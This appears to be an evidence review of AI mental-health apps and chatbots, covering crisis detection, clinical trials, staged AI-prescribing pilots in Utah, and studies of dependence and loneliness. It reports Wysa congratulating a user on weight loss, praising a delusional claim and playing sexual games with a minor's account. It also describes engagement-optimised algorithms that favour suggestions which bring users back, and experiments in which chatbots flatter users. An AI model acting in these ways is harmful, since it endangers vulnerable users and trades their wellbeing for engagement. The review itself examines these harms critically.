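| Earkick and Youper | App store, until April 2026 | Nobody | None published, because both apps disappeared during the project |

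Wysa's consumer app has 6 million users and is open to anyone aged 13 or over. In conversations about eating, testers mentioned rapid weight loss, extreme exercise, vomiting that made them feel better, and red marks on their knuckles, which clinicians recognise as a sign of self-induced vomiting. Wysa asked how often the user purged when upset, offered breathing exercises and, in one reply, congratulated the user on the weight loss. Its crisis procedure started only when a tester named a laxative. When a tester claimed to be able to see the future, Wysa called this "a fantastic source of inspiration and creativity". It also played a sexual version of the game "Never Have I Ever" with an account for a 13-year-old, and answered a romantic message from a minor with "Age is just a number".

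When testers simulated crises on Sonar and Alongside, a person was on the phone to the child's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Common Sense Media concludes that the gap between the products comes from how their makers use people rather than from the technology. Three rated apps are too few to prove that, and the school products also have records of who the student is and whom to phone, while Wysa requires no login. Sonar's coaches are trained staff but not necessarily licensed clinicians, so some of what protects users may not require a clinician.

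The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how many real teenagers encounter them. They provide little evidence about adults and don't cover the separate version of Wysa that schools and health services use. The institute behind the assessment gets part of its funding from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, though Common Sense Media says the companies have no influence over the ratings.

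### Responding to a crisis

When a message to Wysa suggests suicide or self-harm, the app offers the user several options, including "You misunderstood". Testers who chose it could move straight on to another subject. A clinician who hears such a denial keeps asking. The standard suicide assessment, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, covers whether the person has a plan, intends to act, has the means and has done anything recently. In the consumer apps, a user could also open a new chat that had no record of the crisis. In one test, Wysa could not find a safety plan that the tester had written earlier that day.

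An example shows why a developer might include that option. Suppose that 100,000 people use an app and 500 of them are in crisis. The app's detector raises an alarm for 90% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 98% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| No alarm | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
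| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 alarms, or 18%, are real. For each person in crisis there are 199 who are not, and a 2% error rate among those 199 produces about four false alarms, compared with at most one real one. Most people who choose "You misunderstood" are therefore telling the truth, but people in crisis can choose it too.

When crises are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress. At that rate, with 150 people in crisis instead of 500, the same detector would catch 135 of them, but only 6% of its alarms would be real.

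A person who reads the conversation and asks follow-up questions acts as a second test. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges nine out of ten real alarms and nine out of ten false ones. That leaves 405 real alarms and 199 false ones, so two-thirds are real, but the reviewer wrongly dismisses 45 people in crisis. Reviewing all 2,440 alarms at ten minutes each takes about 400 hours. An unsupervised app has to treat all 2,440 people alike. It can show everyone a helpline number, which costs almost nothing, but phoning every family wouldn't be sensible.

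Reviewers can't help the 50 people the software did not flag. In the tests, Alongside's software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a school counsellor checking the alerts might have missed it.

General chatbots may be better than Wysa at recognising a crisis. Grando and Solomonides report that ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly and share reliable resources when people disclose distress. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 models on 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate help. The chatbots recommended help that was too slow in 23 of 415 emergency tests (5.5%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In these cases, they often noted that the person had no suicidal intent, even though the message described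 severe deterioration of another kind.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case needed. The chatbots were right about only 20% of the cases that needed an appointment within a week. If a chatbot misjudges someone's low mood, it is more likely to send them to a doctor too soon than too late. Users who get too many of these warnings could learn to ignore them.

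The chatbots had one large advantage over Wysa in these tests, because each case arrived as a single message of about 560 words that contained every relevant fact. Wysa's testers revealed their symptoms bit by bit, as people usually do. A clinician has to work out which facts are missing and ask for them. The chatbots' makers have since released newer models, though newer models in the study were not consistently better than older ones from the same maker.

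### Answering for mistakes

Licensed clinicians must follow a code of ethics, usually have to keep up their training, and must report certain risks of harm. A state board can take away their licence, and a patient can sue them for malpractice. Common Sense Media points out that mental health apps face no licensing requirement and no malpractice liability. Their makers are still subject to the law. Lawsuits blame chatbots for several suicides, and some US states have restricted AI therapy. But no professional body reviews individual bad replies, and users may never learn that a reply was bad.

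Clinicians also have a duty not to abandon their patients. Earkick and Youper, which together reported more than 3 million users, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 without warning users or referring them elsewhere. Youper disappeared shortly after the researchers sent all five companies their preliminary findings. Neither company publicly explained its app's removal. A therapist who closed a practice this way could expect a complaint to the licensing board.

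### How often the software does harm

Clinical trials are a good place to look for harm because researchers are already following the users. They can record adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant during the trial, whether or not the product caused it. Most app trials don't report them. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, found reports of adverse events in 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, found them in 8 of 37 studies of self-guided digital tools for young people.

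The studies that checked for harm had fairly reassuring results. Linardon and colleagues calculated that 6.7% of app users got clearly worse. The odds of getting worse were no higher than in the control groups, and possibly slightly lower (odds ratio 0.79, plausible range 0.62 to 1.01). Teams that count harms may also take the most care to prevent them, so these results may understate the harm from apps in general.

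Rating one's mood can have side effects. Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, examined 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly recorded their symptoms. Only 15 reported adverse events. The pooled rate of events possibly related to the monitoring was about 4%, and about 2% of participants said their mood had got worse. Nobody can say whether the monitoring caused these problems, because both illnesses come and go. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* lists some ways monitoring could cause harm, including anxiety about choosing the "wrong" answer and guilt about missing a day.

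Asking trial participants directly about harms can reveal some that a symptom score would miss. In *USleep*, a trial of audio recordings for better sleep, 12 participants (3.6% of those who downloaded the app) reported negative effects. Some found the routine too time-consuming or felt more stressed than before, and others found the recordings too loud.

Therapy researchers have been no better at recording adverse events. In 2014, *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* examined trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research and found that none of the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments had recorded adverse events in its final report. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* found that app trials had become more likely to report adverse events over time.

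Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from tests on invented users. Diel and colleagues screened 3,137 articles and included 119 on possible harms to mental health. Of these, 29 studied people using chatbots for mental health support, or how chatbots respond to such requests. Eighteen of the 29 presented chatbots with written cases or standard test questions, and only two examined conversations with real patients. The written cases show that chatbots sometimes reply badly to people at high risk, but they can't show how often real users receive such replies or whether the replies hurt them. The one survey among the 29 suggests that regular users seldom come across harmful content. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established whether bad replies cause harm, or how much.

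Even a large trial with no serious harms would leave room for many. Suppose that a trial the size of the UK AI Security Institute's, with 2,302 people, recorded none. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases is

(1 − *p*)²³⁰²

The chance of seeing no cases among 2,302 participants falls to 5% when *p*, the rate of harm, is about 3/2,302, or 0.13%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The trial would therefore make any rate above 0.13% unlikely, but at that rate, about 13,000 of ten million users would come to harm. The true number could also be zero. To bring the upper limit down to one in 100,000, researchers would need 300,000 participants and no cases. Counting harms after release, as drug regulators do with new medicines, is more practical, but somebody has to collect the reports.

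### Clinicians miss things too

Defenders of the software can fairly reply that clinicians make the same mistakes. Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, pooled studies in which clinicians had predicted which patients would harm themselves. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* gives their result as a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 85%, meaning that the clinicians missed 69 of every 100 people who went on to harm themselves and wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 who did not. The Durham paper also cites a study in which clinicians predicted death by suicide no better than chance.

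Algorithms look more accurate than clinicians in published studies. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reports sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95% across 53 studies. The comparison is loose because the studies of algorithms and clinicians covered different patients and outcomes. Clinicians' accuracy also varies with the setting. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction*, clinicians had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 52% when predicting which patients would injure themselves after a course of treatment. Algorithms also predict rare events poorly. In populations where suicide or self-harm is uncommon, only about 0.1% of the people they flag would go on to harm or kill themselves.

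All of these studies concern the future, but an app that receives an alarming message has to recognise a crisis that has already begun. The triage study comes closer to that task. Its 50 clinicians read the same cases as the chatbots. Two clinicians chose the same level of urgency 63% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed almost as often, 58% of the time. Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded a specialty for only 12 of the clinicians, one of whom was a psychiatrist, so the chatbots were close to doctors in general rather than to specialists. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot.

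When judging from written facts, the software may come close to an ordinary doctor. Common Sense Media concedes that paediatricians miss eating disorders and that emergency doctors miss first episodes of psychosis, but argues that clinicians work inside a system that provides a second chance to catch the error. The patient returns in a month, a colleague reads the notes, or a nurse notices the weight loss. An app could do some of this by keeping a record between conversations and asking again the next day, but that stops if the user deletes the app.

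Common Sense Media also accepts that breathing exercises and a journal are unlikely to seriously harm an adult with mild, passing stress. It objects that the apps can't distinguish that adult from a 15-year-old in the early stages of bulimia, and offer both the same exercises.

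## Is unsupervised advice better than no help?

Comparing an app with a clinician makes sense only for people who could see a clinician. Many can't, and others don't. Cachia and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 80,000 students at 135 American colleges and universities. In it, 76% said they currently needed help with emotional or mental health problems, and 38% had received support from a health professional in the past year. If both figures are shares of all the students, at least half of those who needed help had received no professional support in the past year.

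### Why people go without

Mental health professionals are scarce. Mexico has one psychiatrist for every 100,000 people and the United States has 16, according to Angelucci and colleagues. Rich countries have local shortages too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency that lets companies test AI products under temporary exemptions from some rules, reports that most of Utah's counties have too few mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

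Shame also keeps people from seeking help. In the student survey, 41% believed others would judge them for seeking help, although only 7% said they would judge a fellow student. Cachia and colleagues also cite a finding that 62% of Americans who need care name shame or stigma as an obstacle.

Software avoids much of this. Mindsurf, the app in the Mexican trial, costs about a dollar a month when bought in bulk, and people can use it without being seen in a waiting room. Of its sessions, 37% started between 9 pm and 6 am, and 27% were at weekends, when few therapists work. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research on the Therabot chatbot, says in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that nothing replaces in-person care, but that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around".

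### What a third of a point adds up to

Even a tiny benefit might matter if millions of people received it. The ten-minute programmes in *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* lowered PHQ-9 depression scores by an average of 0.35 points more than a comparison lesson about trout did. Clinicians usually count a 5-point change as one that a patient would notice, so the average gain was 7% of a noticeable one.

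Across a million users, an average gain of 0.35 points would total 350,000 points. The average would be the same whether 70,000 users improved by 5 points each and the rest didn't improve, or everybody improved by 0.35 points and hardly anybody felt the difference.

On the optimistic reading, one noticeable improvement takes 14 users ten minutes each and no clinician's time, which is a good result for so little effort. But the estimate is uncertain. The trial's statistics imply a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.69 points, so the 70,000 could be as low as 3,000 or as high as 137,000.

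Getting a million people to use the software is also harder than making it available to them. Advertisements for the Mexican trial reached 825,727 people, and about 4% of them (31,259) clicked.

The Mexican trial supports a stronger argument for access. Angelucci and colleagues estimate that six months of the app, at a cost of $6, saved each woman two missed days of work, together worth $35 at the minimum wage. They value the relief from depression at nearly $2,400 a woman, about 400 times the cost. This assumes a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, roughly 16 times what a minimum-wage worker in Mexico would earn by working every day of the year. If the year is valued at those earnings instead, the benefit falls to about $150, still 25 times the cost of the app.

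### What people would otherwise do

Many of the software's users already have some help, although the access argument assumes they would otherwise get nothing. In the trial of ten-minute programmes, 31% had seen a therapist, coach or social worker in the past month, and 28% had seen a doctor about their mental health. Of the Mexican women, 31% had visited a therapist in the year before the trial. Neither group is a random sample of app users, but in both, the people who tried the software overlapped with the people in treatment.

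An app could draw people away from therapy or towards it. Someone who feels a little better may decide that a therapist is no longer worth the money. Better sleep and concentration may instead give them the energy to find one, which takes phone calls, forms and some courage. Angelucci and colleagues tested this by asking the women in each survey whether they had seen a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the past 30 days.

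The app raised the share of women who had gone to therapy by 35%, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gap between women with and without the app grew from 3 percentage points after one month to 8 after six. Nearly all of the increase came from women who had started with moderate or severe distress. Women with mild distress went to therapy about as often with the app as without it. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app's own referral service, so most of the others must have found one another way. Therapy explained at most 5% of the app's effect on mental health.

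This is good evidence that an app need not displace care, and the increase in the first month suggests that the app did not delay care on average either. It is weaker evidence about other products. The women had answered an advertisement about emotional wellbeing, and Mindsurf's maker limits its chatbot to mental health and includes a way to reach therapists. A general chatbot may have neither feature. The trial also counted visits rather than diagnoses, so the average would not show whether the app led a few women with an underactive thyroid to put off a blood test.

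Other findings hint that this advice may replace other help. Four weeks after the ten-minute programmes, participants' readiness to change had risen slightly less than in the trout group (d = −0.05). The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's figure for young people who used AI instead of speaking to a real person does not show how many passed up professional help, because a real person could be a friend, and some of them might have spoken to nobody anyway. Most of the young Americans in RAND's survey who sought chatbot advice had told no one. Some of those who kept it to themselves may have had no other source of help, and none had a confidant who could tell them that the chatbot was not enough.

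Groups led by lay people are another option besides clinicians and apps. Angelucci and colleagues cite two earlier trials, in Mexico and India, in which people without professional training led five sessions of group therapy for women. Mental health improved by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, about as much as with Mindsurf. Lay-led groups cost more per person than an app, but the leaders can see who has stopped coming.

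### Does a human helper add much?

Some digital programmes include contact with a therapist and others don't. *Digital Psychotherapies for Adults Experiencing Depressive Symptoms* (Omylinska-Thurston, Aithal and colleagues, 2024) pooled 80 trials with 16,072 participants and compared these formats. Positive numbers favour the digital programme over the control group.

| Format | What the user got | Effect on depression |
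|---|---|---|
| Blended | An automated programme plus some contact with a therapist | 0.73 |
| Human contact | Sessions or messages with a therapist | 0.42 |
| No human contact | An automated programme only | 0.40 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.79 for blended care, but its results section gives 0.73.

The nearly doubled benefit in programmes that added a therapist could be due to chance. If format made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur about half the time (p = 0.48). The comparison is also between different trials, whose patients, control groups and course lengths differed, so something other than the therapist may explain the gap. If human contact were what mattered, programmes built entirely around a therapist should have clearly beaten the automated ones, but they scored 0.42 against 0.40.

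Helpers may still be useful despite this result. The trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly show anything from a benefit of 1.81 to a harm of 0.59, and a real difference between formats could easily go undetected.

The 0.40 for automated programmes is a poor guide to how well a mood recommender would work. Most of the programmes were courses in cognitive behavioural therapy, typically lasting 6 to 12 weeks, and the review excluded studies of programmes that offered only advice, signposting or general education. An app that suggests a walk is more like those excluded programmes.

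The review's interviews with users give a better idea of what a helper does. People who worked alone liked the privacy and going at their own pace, but some found the advice generic or could not tell whether they were using the programme properly. Others found the programme too easy to avoid. In one blended programme, users said a therapist motivated them by confronting them about unfinished sessions.

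*Mental Health, Optimism, and the AI Universe*, a more recent overview by Cerrato and Halamka, reports small improvements in depression and anxiety across 176 app trials and says that apps work best with support from human coaches. It gives no figure for how much the coaches add. The cleanest test would randomly assign people to the same app with or without a coach.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known result for an AI therapist comes from a trial with close human monitoring. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) reports on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, whom a Dartmouth team recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot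 group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks and could continue using it for another four.

Among people with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 after eight. The difference of about 3.5 points is ten times the average gain from the ten-minute programmes. The effect sizes were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating concerns. (Angelucci and colleagues put the benefit for depression at only 1.5 points, citing a 2024 account of the study.)

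The effect may have been larger because the control group was on a waitlist, the users had more severe problems than most people who download a wellness app, and they spent more than six hours with the chatbot on average. The trial split 210 people among three mental health conditions and two arms, about 35 per group, so the estimates are imprecise.

The Dartmouth team also watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user who expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. At that rate, about one intervention for every four users, a million users would need about 260,000 interventions. A general wellness app would need fewer because its users are less ill on average, but no one would step in if the company had no staff watching.

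So the trial is evidence for a supervised chatbot. It cannot show how the 28 incidents would have ended if nobody had read the messages, and its benefit may not extend to other chatbots. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues' own warning that companion chatbots have been neither trained nor evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

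### Between a clinician and nobody

Stepped care is one way to reserve clinicians' time for the people it is likely to help. People start with the least intensive help that might work and move up if they don't improve. An app could do this with the PHQ-9, referring people to a clinician if they still score 10 or more after a month, or immediately if they report thoughts of self-harm. This would partly answer the objection that an app cannot tell a passing low mood from an illness. But it works only if clinicians are available, and a shortage of clinicians made the app attractive to begin with.

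A coach who spends ten minutes a week on each user can look after 210 people in a 35-hour week, whereas a therapist who gives each patient an hour a week can see 35. A million users would need about 4,800 coaches or 29,000 therapists. The coaches would cost a good deal more than a dollar a month per user, but they could notice when somebody stops responding.

Sample review, which Mindsurf uses, is cheaper still, but it misses rare faults. If reviewers read a random 10% of conversations, the chance that they miss a fault that has occurred *k* times is 0.9 to the power *k*. The fault must occur 29 times before they have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so 29 users may get the bad advice first. Reviewers also can't phone a user whose conversation is anonymised, unless a separate system can trace them.

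### Staged release in Utah

A company can also start with full supervision and loosen it as the software proves reliable. In October 2026, Utah authorised Nolla Health to let its AI issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app scores acne severity from photographs, prescribes only topical treatments for mild and moderate cases, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages.

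Utah had already agreed to a similar plan with the company Legion, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The AI may not start a new medicine or change a dose. It must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks.

| Stage | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne | Legion: renewals of psychiatric medicines |
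|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests |
| Review afterwards | A doctor reviews every case at least weekly, for up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews each of the next 1,000 |
| Sampling | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect | Reviewers check a random sample each month |
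| Condition for moving on | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval | More than 98% agreement after the first stage and 99% after the second |

Nolla's patients can also message a doctor through the app at any time.

The numbers in these plans are less reassuring than they seem. If none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, that would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, or one in 167, by the rule of three. A high agreement rate shows that the software does what doctors do, which is useful, but it doesn't show that patients get better.

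Critics object to loosening human review. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warns that this review could become "episodic rather than continuous". Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, urges wariness about Utah's prescription pilots in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). Sunil reports that Bressman and others don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors.

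Much of the plan would carry over to mood advice. A developer could restrict the software to a short list of low-risk suggestions and to adults with mild symptoms, have clinicians approve the advice for the first hundred users, and give every user a way to reach a clinician. Utah has tried something close to this with ElizaChat, an emotional-support chatbot for teenagers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a phased release in school districts with parental consent, alerts to trusted adults in high-risk situations and regular reports to the state. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* says the December 2024 agreement gives the company 30 days to fix the problem if the chatbot strays into conversations that legally require a therapist's licence.

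The 95% agreement target would need to change. A doctor can look at a photograph of acne and say whether the cream is right, but several activities may suit the same low mood. Clinicians in the triage study agreed with each other only 63% of the time, so software could hardly reach 95% agreement with them. A fairer standard might be whether clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The State of Utah reported this level of agreement in early results from its first prescription pilot, with the company Doctronic.

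Reviewers would also need to look at a month of each sampled user's ratings, messages and suggestions, and be able to contact that person. If they checked suggestions one at a time, nearly all would pass, because a walk or a breathing exercise is sensible advice on most evenings. Problems become visible over weeks, such as when someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for reassurance every night, or someone's ratings fall while the app keeps suggesting walks.

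Doctors can also photograph acne again a month later. A person whose mood is getting worse may stop opening the app, so a release could meet a target of zero serious adverse events because nobody heard about them. A staged release of mood advice would need staff to follow up with people who stop using it as well as those who continue.

Finally, the stages test only one version of the software. The trial of Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, did not cover the generative feature that its operator added later. A developer that replaces the model behind its chatbot would have to restart testing with the first hundred users.

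## Do users come to depend on it?

A staged release, with clinicians checking the first users, would catch bad advice but could miss a harm that builds up over a year of sensible advice. For example, users could lose the habit of working out for themselves what to do about a bad evening. Critics call this dependence, but people use the word for at least four different things, one of which is harmless.

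### Four meanings of dependence

| Meaning | The Sunday-evening user a year later | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use that helps | Opens the app most Sundays, takes the walk and has better weeks for it | People who stop do worse than people who continue, but no worse than similar people who never started |
| Loss of coping skill | Cannot think what to do about a 3 without opening the app | People who stop do worse than similar people who never started |
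| Emotional attachment | Misses the chatbot between conversations | Sadness at parting grows with use, whether or not the user's mood improves |
| Displacement of other people | Tells the chatbot about a bad week instead of phoning a sister | Time with other people falls when use begins, or rises when it stops |

People may get worse when they stop using the software because they have lost some ability to manage their mood, or only because they no longer have its help. Someone who takes off their glasses sees badly, but the glasses have not damaged their eyes. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by comparing people who stop with people who never started, and a survey of current users leaves out people who never started.

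### How the habit forms

The simplest mechanism for dependence is relief. A user who feels low, opens the app and soon feels better is more likely to open it next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which people repeat an action that is followed by the end of something unpleasant. This can happen even when the app didn't cause the relief. Suppose 60 in 100 low moods would lift within the hour anyway, and the app raises this to 65. A user who always opens the app sees 65 in 100 low moods lift, and never finds out that 60 of them would have lifted without it.

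Streaks and notifications prompt people to open the app for reasons other than low mood. Someone who skips one evening after forty days of breathing exercises loses the whole streak, so they have more to lose by taking a day off than they did in the first week, even if the exercise helps no more than it did then.

A product optimized for engagement can also learn to bring people back without anyone intending it. Suppose an algorithm earns a point whenever a user returns the next day. After it suggests "call a friend", 30% of users return, because many feel better and have no reason to come back. After "tell me more about it", 60% return. The algorithm will learn to choose the second suggestion more often, even though the first may have done more good.

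In the sycophancy experiments, people were more willing to go back to a chatbot that flattered them, but this may not hold for every product. In *Effects of AI Companions' Sycophancy and Emotional Mimicry on Consumers' Continuance Intention* (2026), companion chatbots that flattered less gave users better social support, which made them more inclined to keep using the chatbot. A company may therefore be able to give honest advice and still keep its customers.

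### Attachment in two month-long experiments

The clearest experiment on attachment is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open language model, Llama 3.1, to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. The versions ranged from a warm one that joked and claimed to have feelings to a cold, formal one. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

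On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment increased over the same month. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and their ratings averaged about 6 points higher with the warm versions. Sadness rose for everyone, but faster with the warm versions, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" that grows while "liking" fades, a pattern that researchers also find in addiction.

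Attachment normally grows in a friendship as novelty wears off and understanding deepens, but people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on. Four weeks of conversation brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Talking about emotional matters instead of British politics also made people rely on the chatbot more, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. This included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so some of the reliance could be useful.

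In an experiment run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (anything, a set personal question or a set impersonal one). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (including distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use).

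The table compares an effect of random assignment with a pattern in how much people chose to talk. The figures are regression coefficients adjusted for each person's starting score, and their sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Outcome after four weeks | Engaging voice instead of text (assigned by chance) | More minutes a day (chosen by the participant) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.03 | +0.03 |
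| Socialising with people | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The experiment didn't assign how long people talked, so the right-hand column can't show whether long conversations make people lonely and dependent. People who were becoming lonelier during the month may have talked longer.

Even the middle column is not a clean experimental result, because Fang and colleagues compared the groups at equal daily use, and the engaging voice itself increased use, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with voice. Their comparison therefore sets unusually talkative text users against ordinary voice users, who may differ in other ways.

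The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the slight average falls in loneliness and socialising over the month. Dependence stayed low for most people, and the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and received $100 for finishing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people doing a small daily task than about people who struggle to stop using a chatbot.

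Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Fang and colleagues hypothesize that such users may come to rely on the chatbot to make decisions and solve problems, and lose confidence in their own ability to do so. This is the hypothesis that matters most for mood-advice software, whose whole job is to suggest what to do next.

### Loneliness and confiding

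*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". People who used the site more tended to report higher wellbeing, but those who used it for companionship tended to report lower wellbeing.

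Confiding more in a chatbot was associated with lower wellbeing only among people who came mainly for companionship, with a coefficient of −0.30. For everyone else, it was associated with slightly higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of 0.08. The difference of 0.38 is based on about 133 people. When the researchers instead identified companionship from how people described their chatbots, the difference shrank to 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

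Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own news story, singles out people with few friends. In the survey, they were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but the link between this use and low wellbeing was about as strong for people with many friends. Zhang and colleagues say that a single survey can't establish cause.

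Such a link could arise just because lonely people choose to use chatbots more. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely and 20% of the rest use chatbots heavily. Then 120 of the 260 heavy users are lonely (46%), compared with 180 of the other 740 people (24%). Heavy users would be almost twice as likely to be lonely even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to stay heavy users and to confide more. People who were using the chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the study measured time with others only at the second survey, so it's unclear whether that time fell before or after chatbot use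 rose. The path from chatbot use through time with others to wellbeing also accounts for a difference in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations, and 63% of the original group had dropped out.

Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a summary by the app maker Veisund, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

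Experiments avoid this problem, but their results at first appear to conflict. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness as much as talking to a person, and that the chatbot eased it after each use over a week. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen student reduced loneliness over time, while daily chats with a supportive chatbot did not. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), that experiment followed nearly 300 first-semester students for two weeks, and the chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

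The two results are consistent if relief lasts for an evening and leaves the next week unchanged. Users would then get into the habit of checking the software without benefiting much. A stranger who texts back, by contrast, can become a friend within two weeks.

### What happened when people stopped

To test the effects of using AI assistants, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

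The people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the ban ended. They also met more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. This is causal evidence that chatbot use displaces human contact, from a study in which 84% of participants named productivity as their most frequent purpose for using ChatGPT.

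The effect is small and uncertain. Of the people assigned to stop for two weeks, 14% dropped out, compared with 26% of the comparison group, and lonelier people may have been more likely to drop out of one group than the other. Participants also knew how long they had to stop, and the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for doing so, compared with $5.71 for the comparison group.

Giving up AI had no detectable effect on mood, so the average user showed no sign of withdrawal. However, everyone in the trial had agreed to give it up in exchange for $40 a week, an offer that the users most attached to a chatbot are most likely to refuse.

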